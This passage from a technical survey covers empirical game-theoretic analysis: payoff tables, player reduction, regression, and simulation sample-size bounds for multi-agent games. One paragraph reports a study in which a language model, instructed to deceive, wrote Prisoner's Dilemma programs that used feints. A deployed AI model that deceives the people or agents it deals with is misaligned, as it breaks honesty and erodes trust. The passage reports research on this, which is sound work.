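The researchers formally define two classes of policy by thresholds on a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player fires the beam. Policies below the lower threshold cooperate, those above the higher one defect, and those in between belong to neither class. In practice, the researchers classified policies by how they were trained. Policies trained where apples were plentiful and hits did little harm were labelled cooperators, and those trained where apples were scarce and hits did a lot of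 harm were labelled defectors.

To fill in a two-by-two table, they drew a cooperator and a defector for each player, played the drawn policies against one another for one episode per combination, entered the scores, and repeated with new draws until the averages settled. This gives four payoffs: $R$ for each of two cooperators, $P$ for each of two defectors, $T$ for a defector facing a cooperator and $S$ for that cooperator. The game counts as a social dilemma if

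$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if, in addition, either $T > R$ (greed, since exploiting a cooperator pays) or $P > S$ (fear, since cooperating with a defector hurts). A game with both is a Prisoner's Dilemma. One with greed alone is called Chicken, and one with fear alone a Stag Hunt. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three types, depending on its settings.

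Sorting policies into cooperators and defectors loses a lot of information. In Wolfpack, some wolves learned to find each other before hunting, while others learned to find the prey and wait, and the payoff table averages over both kinds of cooperation. The table also omits how hard each behaviour is to learn. Larger networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming the beam is the difficult skill, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. Leibo and colleagues' main point is that the same change in the learners had opposite effects in two games with the same type of table.

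Averaging over a class can even change the type of game. In the ten-round dilemma, a policy that always cooperates and tit for tat would both count as cooperators, because neither ever defects first. Against always defecting, they give very different tables:

| Cooperating policy | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 | 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
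| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | Stag Hunt |

If the class contains both, with a share $q$ of tit for tat, then $T = 50 - 36q$, and greed disappears once $q$ exceeds 5/9. The label "Prisoner's Dilemma" would then depend on how many networks of each kind the training runs happened to produce. An analyst can check for this by splitting a class in two and testing whether the halves give the same type of game.

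*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes an extension of this approach to any number of players, still with two separate sets of policies. More recent work on social dilemmas uses language models, which can supply strategies in two ways.

### Programs written by language models, and the models themselves

A language model can write a strategy as a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game of collecting coins on a grid. The programs could read each other's source code before moving. The researchers gave the model one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps. The instructions produced recognisably different programs. Only those written under the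 deceptive instruction used feints, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

A few changes of wording can therefore produce a varied list of strategies, and people can inspect each one, unlike a neural network. The variety is limited in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose famous strategies appear throughout a model's training data. The researchers included the coin game partly because it has no such well-known strategies.

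The other way is to let the language model itself play, so that choosing a strategy means choosing a model. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that a written rule or trained network is made for one game, so it is hard to define "the same" agent once the rules change, whereas a language model can read the new rules and keep playing. They matched six models in every combination across four social dilemmas, and also changed the rules in ways meant to support cooperation, such as letting players sign contracts or hand their move to a mediator. The models consistently defected in the unchanged dilemmas. With the added rules, cooperation became more common as the more successful models took over a simulated population.

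In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (October 2026), Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues treat the choice among ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as a move in a game of its own. The models have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and every pair played five classic two-player games, 300 times each. Larger models did only slightly better, with a correlation between size and payoff of 0.37. The correlation was 0.66 in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, and 0.12 in Stag Hunt. The smallest model, Granite 4.1 3B, had the highest average payoff in three of the five games. Ten models are few for estimating a correlation, and all of them are much weaker than the strongest systems available.

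Mammadli and colleagues also call their repetitions seeds, but these are repeated plays between finished models, without retraining. To find out how many plays they needed, they measured the share of the 45 model pairs whose gap in average score was large enough to detect reliably. That share stopped rising at about 150 plays. They state this for every game in the main text, but in the appendix they limit it to games that reached the significance threshold at all. Some games never did, even with 300 plays.

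Their formula explains the levelling-off. The smallest gap they can detect between models $A$ and $B$ after $K$ plays against each of $M$ shared opponents is

$$\delta(K) = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{M}},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much each model's score varies from one play to the next, and $\omega$ measures how much the gap between them varies from one opponent to another. More plays shrink the $\sigma$ terms but leave $\omega$ alone. With ten models, each pair has eight shared opponents, so $\delta$ cannot fall below about $\omega$. Beyond that point only more opponents help, which makes the length of the list a statistical matter as well as a strategic one.

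A model's name also does not fully specify a strategy. These models played single rounds with no memory of earlier ones, under fixed prompts and sampling settings. The same model with a different prompt or a record of past play is a different strategy, and the payoffs estimated for one may poorly predict the other's.

### How a bad list shows

Near-duplicate strategies are the easiest fault to spot, because their rows in the payoff table match to within sampling error. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide a budget among several battlefields, Mammadli and colleagues found that all ten models spread their budgets almost evenly and scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. In Chicken, the 3-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Granite played the same strategy, never choosing the risky move, while the 8-billion-parameter version chose it 96 per cent of the time.

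Duplicates distort any comparison that averages over the list of candidates. In the three-bidder auction, bidding 0.3 earns an average of 38.8 against rivals drawn evenly from the three fractions, and bidding 0.5 earns 37.2. If the analyst adds 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72, and they perform exactly like 0.7, then 0.5 leads by 33.6 to 33.3 when averaged over the six candidates. The only equilibrium still has everyone bidding 0.3. Li and Wellman prefer scoring against an equilibrium partly because a strategy can raise its average by doing well against weak opponents. In the first version of their negotiation game, fictitious co-play ranked tenth of the fourteen training methods by average score and last by loss against the equilibrium.

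A missing exploiter is harder to see because it leaves no trace in the table. The remedy is to ask what would exploit each successful strategy and add that, even if it looks crude. Among Li and Wellman's written rules, Soft accepts every offer, while Tough never accepts and always proposes the split that is best for itself. Tough does badly overall, but it is the best response to Soft, and without it a table of agreeable strategies would make accepting every offer look safe. Where no simple rule comes to mind, the analyst can train an opponent to exploit the strategy, which is the idea behind PSRO.

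The last sign is a conclusion that changes when one strategy is added or removed. The analyst can test for this without new simulations by deleting each candidate in turn and solving the table again. In the auction, deleting 0.3 changes the equilibrium to everyone bidding 0.5, so the original result depends on that candidate.

Deleting strategies tests only those already listed, so a stopping rule must also cover strategies not yet added. In the study of 44 bidding rules, Wellman and colleagues stopped work on an environment only when they had covered a broad range of known approaches, confirmed or refuted every candidate equilibrium they had evaluated, and tested each rule that did well in any environment against the equilibria of all the others. Meeting these conditions took tens of CPU-years over about six months.

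## Building the payoff table and keeping its cost down

After listing the strategies, an analyst needs to find out what each one earns against the others. The straightforward method, which the survey by Wellman and colleagues calls direct estimation, is to simulate each profile many times and average each player's payoff over the runs. It assumes nothing about the game beyond what is in the simulator, so there is little reason to use a more complex method when the game is small and the simulator is fast. When direct estimation is impractical, the reason is usually that there are too many profiles to simulate.

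### Counting profiles

If $n$ players each choose from the same $|S|$ strategies, there are $|S|^n$ profiles. For 20 players and three strategies that is $3^{20}$, or about 3.49 billion. In a symmetric game only the number of players using each strategy matters, which leaves far fewer cases. To count them, write the 20 players as a row of dots and insert two bars, so that the dots before the first bar use the first strategy, those between the bars use the second, and the rest use the third. Each profile is one way of placing two bars among 22 positions, which gives 231. The general formula is

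$$\binom{n+|S|-1}{n}.$$

If the players really are interchangeable, symmetry reduces the number of profiles in this example by a factor of about 15 million. The number still grows quickly as strategies are added. A fourth strategy raises it from 231 to 1,771, and 20 players with ten strategies have 10,015,005 profiles. *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) gives the example of 15 players and 15 strategies, which has over 77 million profiles. Simulating them all at one second per profile would take more than two years.

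When players are interchangeable only within a role, the total number of profiles is the product of the numbers for each role. Ten buyers and ten sellers with three strategies each have 66 × 66 = 4,356 profiles, compared with 231 if all twenty traders were interchangeable. Vytelingum, Cliff and Jennings studied a market of this kind and compared their three strategies only two at a time, which takes 121 profiles per pair.

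The heuristic payoff table stores a symmetric game by these counts. Each row is one profile, listing how many players use each strategy and then what each of those players earns. The table below shows the survey's three-bidder auction in this form, with each row estimated from 10,000 simulations.

| Bidders at 0.3 | Each earns | Bidders at 0.5 | Each earns | Bidders at 0.7 | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
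| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

A dash means nobody in that row uses the strategy, so it has no payoff there. The ten rows hold 18 payoffs, while the ordinary three-player table has 27 cells with three payoffs each.

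A bidder's gain from switching is the difference between its payoffs in two rows. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. If one of them moves to 0.5, the second row applies and that bidder earns 44.2, so the move lowers its payoff by 7.3. The 44.7 and 44.2 within the second row are the payoffs of different bidders in the same auction, so their difference doesn't measure the gain from switching.

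### What the runs cost

The survey's table took 100,000 simulated auctions, which is a small job. The IBM group's 2002 study, with twenty traders and three strategies, was a larger job for its time. The group ran 2,500 simulations for each of the table's 231 entries, which took an afternoon on seven workstations.

That many runs would be impractical with a slow simulator. Cassell (2014) reports in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that a single run of the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game takes over seven CPU-hours. At that rate, the 577,500 runs behind the IBM table would take about 460 CPU-years.

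Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, had a similar problem with the competition's travel game, in which eight programs bid for flights, hotels and entertainment. They wanted to compare 35 versions of their own program. Each game took about ten minutes, and they needed about 12 games for a usable average, so each profile took about two hours. Even with symmetry, eight players and 35 strategies make 118 million profiles, which would take 236 million hours, or roughly 27,000 years, to simulate.

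A fast simulator does not solve the problem, because analysts then want more precision. In their study of 44 bidding rules for simultaneous auctions, which took tens of CPU-years, Wellman and colleagues simulated each of about 29,000 profiles, spread across five environments, at least a million times. They covered about 10 per cent of the possible profiles in the environment with three bidders and 0.03 per cent in the one with eight.

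They could still confirm an equilibrium in every environment, because checking one profile takes much less data than filling the table. The analyst needs only the payoffs in that profile and in the profiles that one player can reach by switching. With 20 players and ten strategies again, a candidate that mixes two of the strategies can produce 21 profiles. If one player switches to one of the other eight strategies, the remaining 19 can split between the two in 20 ways, which adds 160 profiles. The check therefore needs 181 of the ten million profiles in the full table. However, other equilibria may exist among the profiles nobody simulated.

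### Treating many players as a few

In a market of a hundred traders, one trader's payoff probably changes little if 37 rather than 36 of the others use a given strategy. *Player reduction* takes advantage of this by building a table for only a few players and filling it with payoffs from simulations of the full game. Three versions are in use, and they differ in which full-game simulation supplies each entry. Below, $n$ is the number of players in the full game, $p$ is the number in the reduced game, $s$ is a player's own strategy, and $r$ is the list of strategies chosen by the other $p-1$ reduced players. The notation $k \times r$ means the list $r$ repeated $k$ times.

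*Hierarchical reduction*, which Wellman, Reeves and colleagues introduced for the travel game, has each reduced player choose for a whole block of $n/p$ agents:

$$u^{(p)}(s, r) = u\big(s;\ \tfrac{n}{p}\times r,\ (\tfrac{n}{p}-1)\times s\big).$$

With eight agents and four reduced players, each reduced player's choice sets the strategy of two agents. This cut the number of profiles from 118 million to 73,815, and reducing to two players cut it to 630. After running simulations almost continuously for more than ten months, the team had sampled 467 of the 630 profiles but only 1,775 of the 73,815.

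They also looked at the one-player version, in which each program meets only copies of itself, so the table contains no strategic interaction. Its winner led by about 250 points. But the team had designed a program expressly to do well against itself, and the winner appears in none of the five pure equilibria they confirmed in the two-player version.

The weakness of hierarchical reduction is that when a player switches strategy, its whole block of agents switches too, whereas Nash equilibrium is about one agent switching alone. A standard auction shows how large the resulting error can be. Four bidders have private values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids a fixed fraction of its value, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The equilibrium fraction is 3/4. Reducing the game to two players lowers it to 2/3, because each player now sets the fraction for two bidders who also compete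 with one another, so raising it makes them bid partly against each other. Still, 2/3 is much better than the 1/2 that comes from studying an auction with only two bidders, since its regret in the four-bidder auction is nearly ten times smaller.

Hierarchical reduction can also lose equilibria of the full game or add ones that the full game lacks, which is a more serious error than a shifted number. Wiedenbeck and Wellman describe a game in which agents pay to create links in a network and benefit from being connected. Suppose no single agent gains by creating links when nobody else does, so that creating no links is an equilibrium of the full game. A block of agents acting together might build enough of a network to cover the cost, and the reduced game would then lose that equilibrium. With other costs, a single agent could stop paying and still benefit from the network, but a block that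 stopped would bring the network down. The reduced game would then have an equilibrium that the full game lacks.

*Twins reduction* goes to the other extreme. There are two reduced players, and each treats itself as one agent and the other player as everyone else:

$$u^{(2)}(s, r) = u\big(s;\ (n-1)\times r\big).$$

*Deviation-preserving reduction*, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman proposed, keeps that idea and allows more players. Each still stands for one agent when computing its own payoff, and the other reduced players share out the remaining $n-1$ agents between them:

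$$u^{(p)}(s, r) = u\big(s;\ \tfrac{n-1}{p-1}\times r\big).$$

When a game with 21 agents and ten strategies is reduced to five players, each player's four opponents stand for 20/4 = 5 agents each. If two reduced players choose strategy A, one chooses B and two choose C, a player using A has one opponent on A, one on B and two on C. Counting that player as a single agent, its payoff comes from the full-game profile with 6 agents on A, 5 on B and 10 on C. The payoff to B comes from the profile with 10, 1 and 10 agents, and the payoff to C from the one with 10, 5 and 6. Each reduced profile therefore needs one full-game profile for each strategy present in it. The reduced game has 2,002 profiles, which require 7,150 full-game profiles in total, about one two-thousandth of the 14,307,150 in the full game.

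A reduced game can give players different incentives than the same situation with fewer players. When this method reduces the five-bidder sequential auction to three players, a player who alone switches from 0.3 to 0.5 gains, just as one of the five bidders would. In the actual three-bidder auction, the same switch lowers the bidder's payoff by 7.3.

Under both twins reduction and deviation-preserving reduction, a profile in which all players use the same pure strategy $s$ is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. Checking this requires only the payoffs to $s$ and to each alternative strategy when the other $n-1$ agents play $s$, and both reductions take those payoffs directly from the full game.

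For mixtures there is no such guarantee. Suppose each of 20 opponents tosses a coin to choose between A and B. If the tosses are independent, the number choosing A averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2.2. In the five-player reduction, four tosses each decide for five agents, which raises the standard deviation to 5. In the twins reduction, one toss decides for all 20, which raises it to 10. This extra spread doesn't affect expected payoffs if payoffs change linearly with the number of opponents choosing A, but it does if they curve.

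Player reduction works badly when payoffs jump at a threshold. Suppose 21 commuters each choose between a train, whose payoff is 0, and a road, whose payoff is 1 if the number of drivers is within its capacity of 15 and −1 if not. In the five-player reduction, the road can only have 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 cars when a given commuter drives, so any capacity from 11 to 15 gives the same reduced game. In its mixed equilibrium, each commuter drives with probability 0.61. In the full game, that probability is 0.52 if the capacity is 11 and 0.72 if it is 15.

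The reduced table does not reveal this error, but simulating its solution in the full game does. If the road has room for 15 cars and everyone drives with probability 0.61, a driver finds the road clear about 85 per cent of the time, and a commuter who switched to always driving would gain about 0.27. This check is practical when the solution mixes only a few strategies, and there is little reason to skip it.

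Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the three reductions on games small enough to analyse in full, mostly with 12 agents and six strategies. For every size of hierarchical reduction, some deviation-preserving reduction gave solutions with lower regret from fewer simulated profiles. How close the solutions came to the full game's equilibrium depended on the game. The straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities ranges from 0, for identical mixtures, to 1.41. In congestion games, where a facility gets worse as more agents use it, the distance with four reduced players was 0.022 for the deviation-preserving reduction and 0.117 for the hierarchical one. In a simulated game about issuing credit, the distances were 0.640 and 0.860, but with six reduced players the hierarchical reduction came closer. They computed only one equilibrium per game, so part of the measured distance may be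 the distance between two genuine equilibria.

In the credit game, the two-player twins reduction also made many strategies look dominated, meaning that some alternative always did better, although none was dominated in the full game. Moving to four players removed nearly all of these mistakes. Pruning strategies based on a two-player table may therefore discard good ones. A reduction may also have too few players if the equilibrium shifts when the analyst adds one, or if the solution mixes as many strategies as there are reduced players. In the second case, the full game's equilibrium may use more strategies than any profile in the table can hold.

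*Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Brinkman, 2018) has the largest check, on simulated financial markets with up to 216 traders. Brinkman reduced these games to four or six players by the deviation-preserving method. With 216 traders and six players, each opponent stands for 43 traders. According to the survey, Brinkman verified statistically that the regret due to the reduction was small compared with the variability of the market models. This is good evidence for markets in which each trader has a small effect on the rest, but it would not carry over to a market with a threshold, such as a bank run that starts once a certain number of depositors withdraw.

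### Learning the payoff function from a sample

Player reduction determines which profiles to simulate, and it wastes data. The run with 6, 5 and 10 agents on A, B and C yields payoffs for all three strategies, but the reduction uses only the payoff to A. The alternative is to simulate whichever profiles are convenient, fit a function to the resulting payoffs, and use it to estimate the missing ones.

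In the survey's example, an analyst wants to add a bidding fraction of 0.4 to the three-bidder auction without simulating it. Against two rivals at 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 with 0.3 and 44.2 with 0.5. Averaging the two gives an estimate of 47.85 for 0.4, while simulation gives 50.48. For a bidder at 0.3 who faces one rival at 0.3 and one at 0.4, the same method gives 48.1, and simulation gives 47.2.

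Interpolation correctly ranks 0.4 below 0.3, but it puts the loss at 3.7 when it is really about 1. It also has a more basic flaw when used to look for new strategies. An average of two payoffs is never higher than the larger of them, so a strategy halfway between two listed ones can never be estimated as strictly the best response to listed opponents, however good it really is.

A parabola through the payoffs for fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 against two rivals at 0.3 gives an estimate of 48.85 at 0.4, which cuts the error from 2.6 to 1.6. The parabola peaks at about 0.22, which supports the earlier hunch that 0.2 is the next candidate to simulate. Because that peak lies outside the simulated range, 0.2 still needs to be simulated.

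Interpolating between bidding fractions requires strategies that lie along a scale. According to the survey, Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007) were the first to fit payoff functions to simulation data, and their method also relied on such a continuous scale. When the strategies are unrelated programs, a regression can instead use the number of players running each program. Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman, in *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*, describe each profile by these counts, as the heuristic payoff table does, and fit one payoff function per strategy, using every simulated profile in which at least one player chose it.

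Their main tool is *Gaussian process regression*, which predicts a payoff as a weighted sum of the observed ones. The weights depend on how similar the profiles are, and the similarity of two profiles $a$ and $b$ is

$$k(a,b) = c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $\lVert a-b\rVert$ is the distance between their counts and $c$ is a scale factor. The length $\ell$ sets how many players must switch before the payoff can change much, and the program estimates it from the data. Wiedenbeck and colleagues had to keep it between 1 and the number of players. An estimate pressed up against either limit was sometimes a sign of a poor fit.

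In the first results, the average error was low but the equilibria were surprisingly bad. The errors were at the edges of the profile space, where nobody or only one player uses some strategy. These profiles are rare in a random sample, but equilibria lie on the edges because they usually mix only a few strategies. Adding many more edge profiles to the data fixed much of the problem. An analyst who reports only the average error over random profiles would miss this problem.

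Solving the game also requires computing each strategy's expected payoff against a mixture, which is a sum over a very large number of profiles. Wiedenbeck and colleagues tried several approximations. Averaging over randomly drawn profiles was accurate but too noisy for most equilibrium-finding programs, and using only the most typical profile gave smooth but biased estimates. Replacing the sum with an integral worked best.

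They then compared the fitted functions with deviation-preserving reduction on 120 random games of 33, 65 or 129 players. Although they chose the numbers of players and the simulated profiles to suit the reduction, regression had lower payoff errors at every size and on nearly every type of game. It also did better on regret, by a somewhat smaller margin. When payoffs were noisy, regression could also spread its simulation runs over many profiles, whereas the reduction benefited from repeating each one. All of these games came from compact formulas, which gave the researchers exact answers to compare against, but a simulator of trading programs may have less regular payoffs.

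The choice of function matters. When Wiedenbeck and Wellman filled in a twins reduction by linear regression on the counts, the solutions had about ten times the regret of those from the other reductions, because the payoffs were not linear. Cross-validation, which the survey says Jordan and Wellman used in 2009, helps avoid a poor choice. The analyst holds back some of the simulation data, fits competing models to the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. The same test can help decide whether two strategies are similar enough to pool their samples.

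Later work has changed what the function predicts. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trains a neural network that takes a mixture as input and returns the expected payoff of each pure strategy against it, so the large sum no longer has to be computed. Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023) learn a single model for a family of games, such as auctions with varying numbers of bidders.

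All these methods search a fitted function for equilibria, and the search will settle on a mixture that looks stable only because of an error in the fit as readily as on a real equilibrium. Most profiles are never simulated, which leaves many chances for such errors. Shao and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, bias their estimates conservatively so that the search favours equilibria supported by more data. Sokota and colleagues draw new samples from the simulator near each candidate equilibrium, refit the network and solve again, which concentrates simulation where an error would change the answer.

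## How many simulations are enough

In the three-bidder auction, a bidder facing two rivals at 0.5 earned an estimated 0.1 more by bidding 0.3 than by bidding 0.5, and the list of equilibria depends on the sign of that gap. Suppose a bidder's earnings have a standard deviation of 20 across runs. An average over 10,000 runs then has a standard error of 0.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.28. If bidding 0.3 really is better by 0.1, about 36 per cent of repeated studies would find the opposite and wrongly report "everyone bids 0.5" as an equilibrium. If bidding 0.5 really is better by 0.1, the same share of studies would miss that equilibrium. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05, half the gap, would take 320,000 runs of each profile.

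Wellman and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 100 randomly generated versions of the sequential auction. Each version had three bidders, four goods and three bidding fractions (0, 0.5 and 1), which gives 27 profiles because the bidders were not interchangeable. They simulated every profile 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 times and listed the apparent equilibria at each count. They then used 10,000 runs per profile to decide which were genuine. Many of the equilibria listed after 100 runs were spurious, and the number of spurious ones fell steadily as the runs increased.

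A profile passed if its estimated regret was below a tolerance, which was wider when there were fewer runs. This partly explains the result, because a wide tolerance rarely excludes a genuine equilibrium but admits many spurious ones. With no tolerance, fewer profiles would pass, but a genuine equilibrium would fail whenever noise made some deviation look slightly better.

### What accurate payoffs guarantee

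Equilibria can appear and vanish abruptly, but regret changes gradually. Let $e$ be the largest error in any payoff in the table. A profile's regret is the difference between two payoffs, each of which can be wrong by at most $e$, so the estimated regret is within $2e$ of the true one. Two guarantees follow:

- Every equilibrium of the restricted game has a regret of at most $2e$ in the empirical game.
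- Every profile with a regret of at most $2e$ in the empirical game has a regret of at most $4e$ in the restricted game.

The proof takes one line. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s true payoff and $\hat u_i$ for the estimate, let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium of the restricted game, and let $s$ be any strategy player $i$ might switch to. Then

$$\hat u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) + e \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + e \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + 2e.$$

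The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because no player gains by leaving an equilibrium. If $\sigma$ instead has a regret of $2e$ in the empirical game, the same steps with the two games swapped add another $2e$, which gives the second guarantee. The argument also covers mixtures, because a mixture's payoff is an average of table entries and its error cannot exceed the largest error among them. Tuyls and colleagues proved that an exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most $2e$ in the restricted game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proved both guarantees in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*.

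If every estimated payoff is within $e$ of its true value, an equilibrium of the empirical game has a true regret of at most $2e$, so an analyst who needs only one good profile can solve the empirical game and use the result. Finding every equilibrium of the true game means listing all profiles with an estimated regret of up to $2e$, some of which will not be true equilibria. In the auction, "everyone bids 0.5" has an estimated regret of 0.1, so it belongs on that list unless every payoff estimate is off by less than 0.05.

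*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extends the reasoning to other quantities. The error in the players' average payoff in a profile is at most $e$, so this average is easier to estimate than regret. The geometric mean, another common measure of welfare, has no such limit, because a small change in one player's payoff can change it sharply when that payoff is close to zero.

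All of this applies only to the restricted game. The policies in the ten-round dilemma are deterministic, so a single run gives each payoff exactly and $e$ is zero. The cooperative equilibrium still has a regret of 2 in the full game.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

The guarantee is useful only if the analyst knows how large $e$ is. Hoeffding's inequality supplies a limit. If a payoff always falls within a range of width $c$, the chance that an average of $m$ independent runs is wrong by more than $e$ is at most $2\exp(-2me^2/c^2)$. The table contains many payoffs, and all of them have to be accurate at once. With $K$ payoffs and an acceptable overall chance of failure $d$, the simplest correction allows each payoff a failure chance of $d/K$. Solving for $m$ gives

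$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/d)}{2e^2}.$$

A two-player game with three strategies each has nine profiles and $K = 18$ payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a failure chance of 0.05 and a target error of 0.05, the formula gives 1,316 runs per profile. Reducing the target error to 0.01 raises this to about 32,900. The number of payoffs matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. At a target error of 0.05, increasing the number of payoffs from 18 to 1,800 raises the runs per profile from 1,316 to 2,237, although there are also a hundred times as many profiles to run.

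Tuyls and colleagues applied these limits to real tables, including a comparison of three AlphaGo versions with only 63, 65 and 133 recorded games per pair. With a confidence of at least 0.78, every payoff in that table was within 0.15 of the truth. The general $2e$ limit on the equilibrium's regret is then 0.30, but the limit for this table is 0.15, because the payoffs are chances of winning and a version playing against itself wins exactly half its games, with no error. Even so, a player who switched versions might go from winning 50 per cent of games to winning 65 per cent.

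Their Leduc poker table also had 18 payoffs, each averaged over 100 games. A game could pay anything from −13 to 13, and a range of 26 instead of 1 multiplies the required runs by $26^2 = 676$. Being 95% confident that all the payoffs are accurate to within 0.05 would have taken 886,000 games per profile. The table needs less accuracy than that. In its one pure equilibrium, the player who loses less by switching still loses 0.45, so errors of up to 0.225 could not overturn the equilibrium. By the formula above, reaching that accuracy with the same confidence still takes about 44,000 games per profile.

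The Hoeffding figure depends only on the range, so it is the same for a payoff that hardly varies as for one that swings from one end of the range to the other. Bennett's inequality uses the variance as well. If $v$ is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{2K}{d}\left(\frac{c}{3e} + \frac{v}{e^2}\right).$$

For the same 18 payoffs with a range of 1, the two formulas compare as follows.

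| Largest standard deviation | Formula | Runs per profile, error 0.05 | Runs per profile, error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Hoeffding | 1,316 | 32,897 |
| 0.1 | Bennett | 141 | 1,755 |
| 0.3 | Bennett | 562 | 12,282 |
| 0.5 | Bennett | 1,404 | 33,335 |

Bennett's formula requires far fewer simulations when payoffs vary little compared with their range, and the saving grows as the target error shrinks. It requires slightly more when the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for a range of 1. Games that pay 1 for a win and 0 for a loss reach that maximum when the players are evenly matched, so the formula saves no simulations in the close contests that analysts most want to settle.

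The payoff variances are unknown before the simulator runs, so Cousins and colleagues use a version of the bound that estimates each variance from the same runs and adds an allowance for error in that estimate. Every version assumes independent runs. For a training method, this means training again with new seeds, not playing more games between the same networks.

### Checking the answer afterwards

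These formulas have to hold for any distribution of payoffs and for every entry in the table at once, so they usually overstate the error. After running the simulations, the analyst can use the sampled payoffs to estimate how far off a particular result might be.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two goods, each bids 0.3 or 0.7 of a good's added value, and each has three possible valuations. After 20 runs per profile, the Bennett bound implied that payoff errors could be as large as 5.63 and regret as large as 11.26, which is too loose to be of much use given the scale of the game's payoffs. The empirical game had one symmetric equilibrium, in which each bidder chooses 0.3 with probability 0.35.

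They then bootstrapped over individual runs instead of training seeds. For each cell of the table, they drew 20 payoffs at random from the 20 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and averaged them. In the resulting table, the original equilibrium had a regret of 0.14. Across fifty such tables, its regret averaged 0.24, with a median of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.72. The equilibrium's true regret was 0.01.

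That outcome was somewhat lucky, since 0.01 lies at the favourable end of the fifty values. Even so, Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, who proposed the method in 2014, found that bootstrapped regret often matched true regret well. The method has no guarantee, however, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or contain outliers. For example, a trading rule that earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other has a true average of −0.1. There is an 82 per cent chance that twenty runs will contain no loss, in which case every resampled average will be exactly 10 and the bootstrap will show no uncertainty. Hoeffding's formula avoids this mistake if the analyst knows a loss of 1,000 is possible and sets the range accordingly.

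Bootstrapping suits games whose payoffs have no rare extremes. In a simulated market that occasionally crashes, the analyst should check that the runs include some crashes before bootstrapping.

### Getting more out of each run

Luck in a simulation often has a visible source. A bidder who happens to value the goods highly will earn more, whatever rule it follows. *Control variates* are measurable quantities of this kind, and an analyst can use them to correct an average for the luck of the draw. If $\bar y$ is the average payoff over the runs, $\bar x$ the average of the control variate, $\mu$ its known long-run average and $b$ the amount by which the payoff rises per unit of $x$, the corrected estimate is

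$$\bar y - b(\bar x - \mu).$$

Suppose a strategy earned 52 on average in runs where demand averaged 110, while its long-run average is 100. If each extra unit of demand adds 0.3 to the payoff, the corrected estimate is 52 − 0.3 × 10 = 49.

Researchers used this correction in the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, where consumer demand varies a lot and each run takes hours. They estimated the link between demand and payoff from the simulation data, combined it with the known distribution of demand, and cut the number of runs they needed by up to half. If demand and payoff have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the payoff estimate falls by a fraction $r^2$, so halving the number of runs requires a correlation of about 0.7. Similar corrections made it possible to rank poker programs of nearly equal strength.

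Reusing random draws can also help. Cousins and colleagues distinguish the number of random conditions a study needs, such as sets of bidders' valuations, from the number of simulator runs. When the valuations come from costly market research, the analyst can run every profile on each set. This usually makes comparisons more precise too, because a set of high valuations raises both payoffs being compared, and much of the random variation cancels out in the difference.

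### Putting the runs where they matter

Giving every profile the same number of runs is wasteful, since some profiles are plainly not equilibria after a handful. Jordan and colleagues proposed a search that estimates each profile's chance of having the lowest regret in the game, then simulates the profile where more runs are likely to change those estimates most. They tested it on a 35-profile version of the supply-chain game, adding artificial noise to known payoffs so they could calculate the true regret of each answer.

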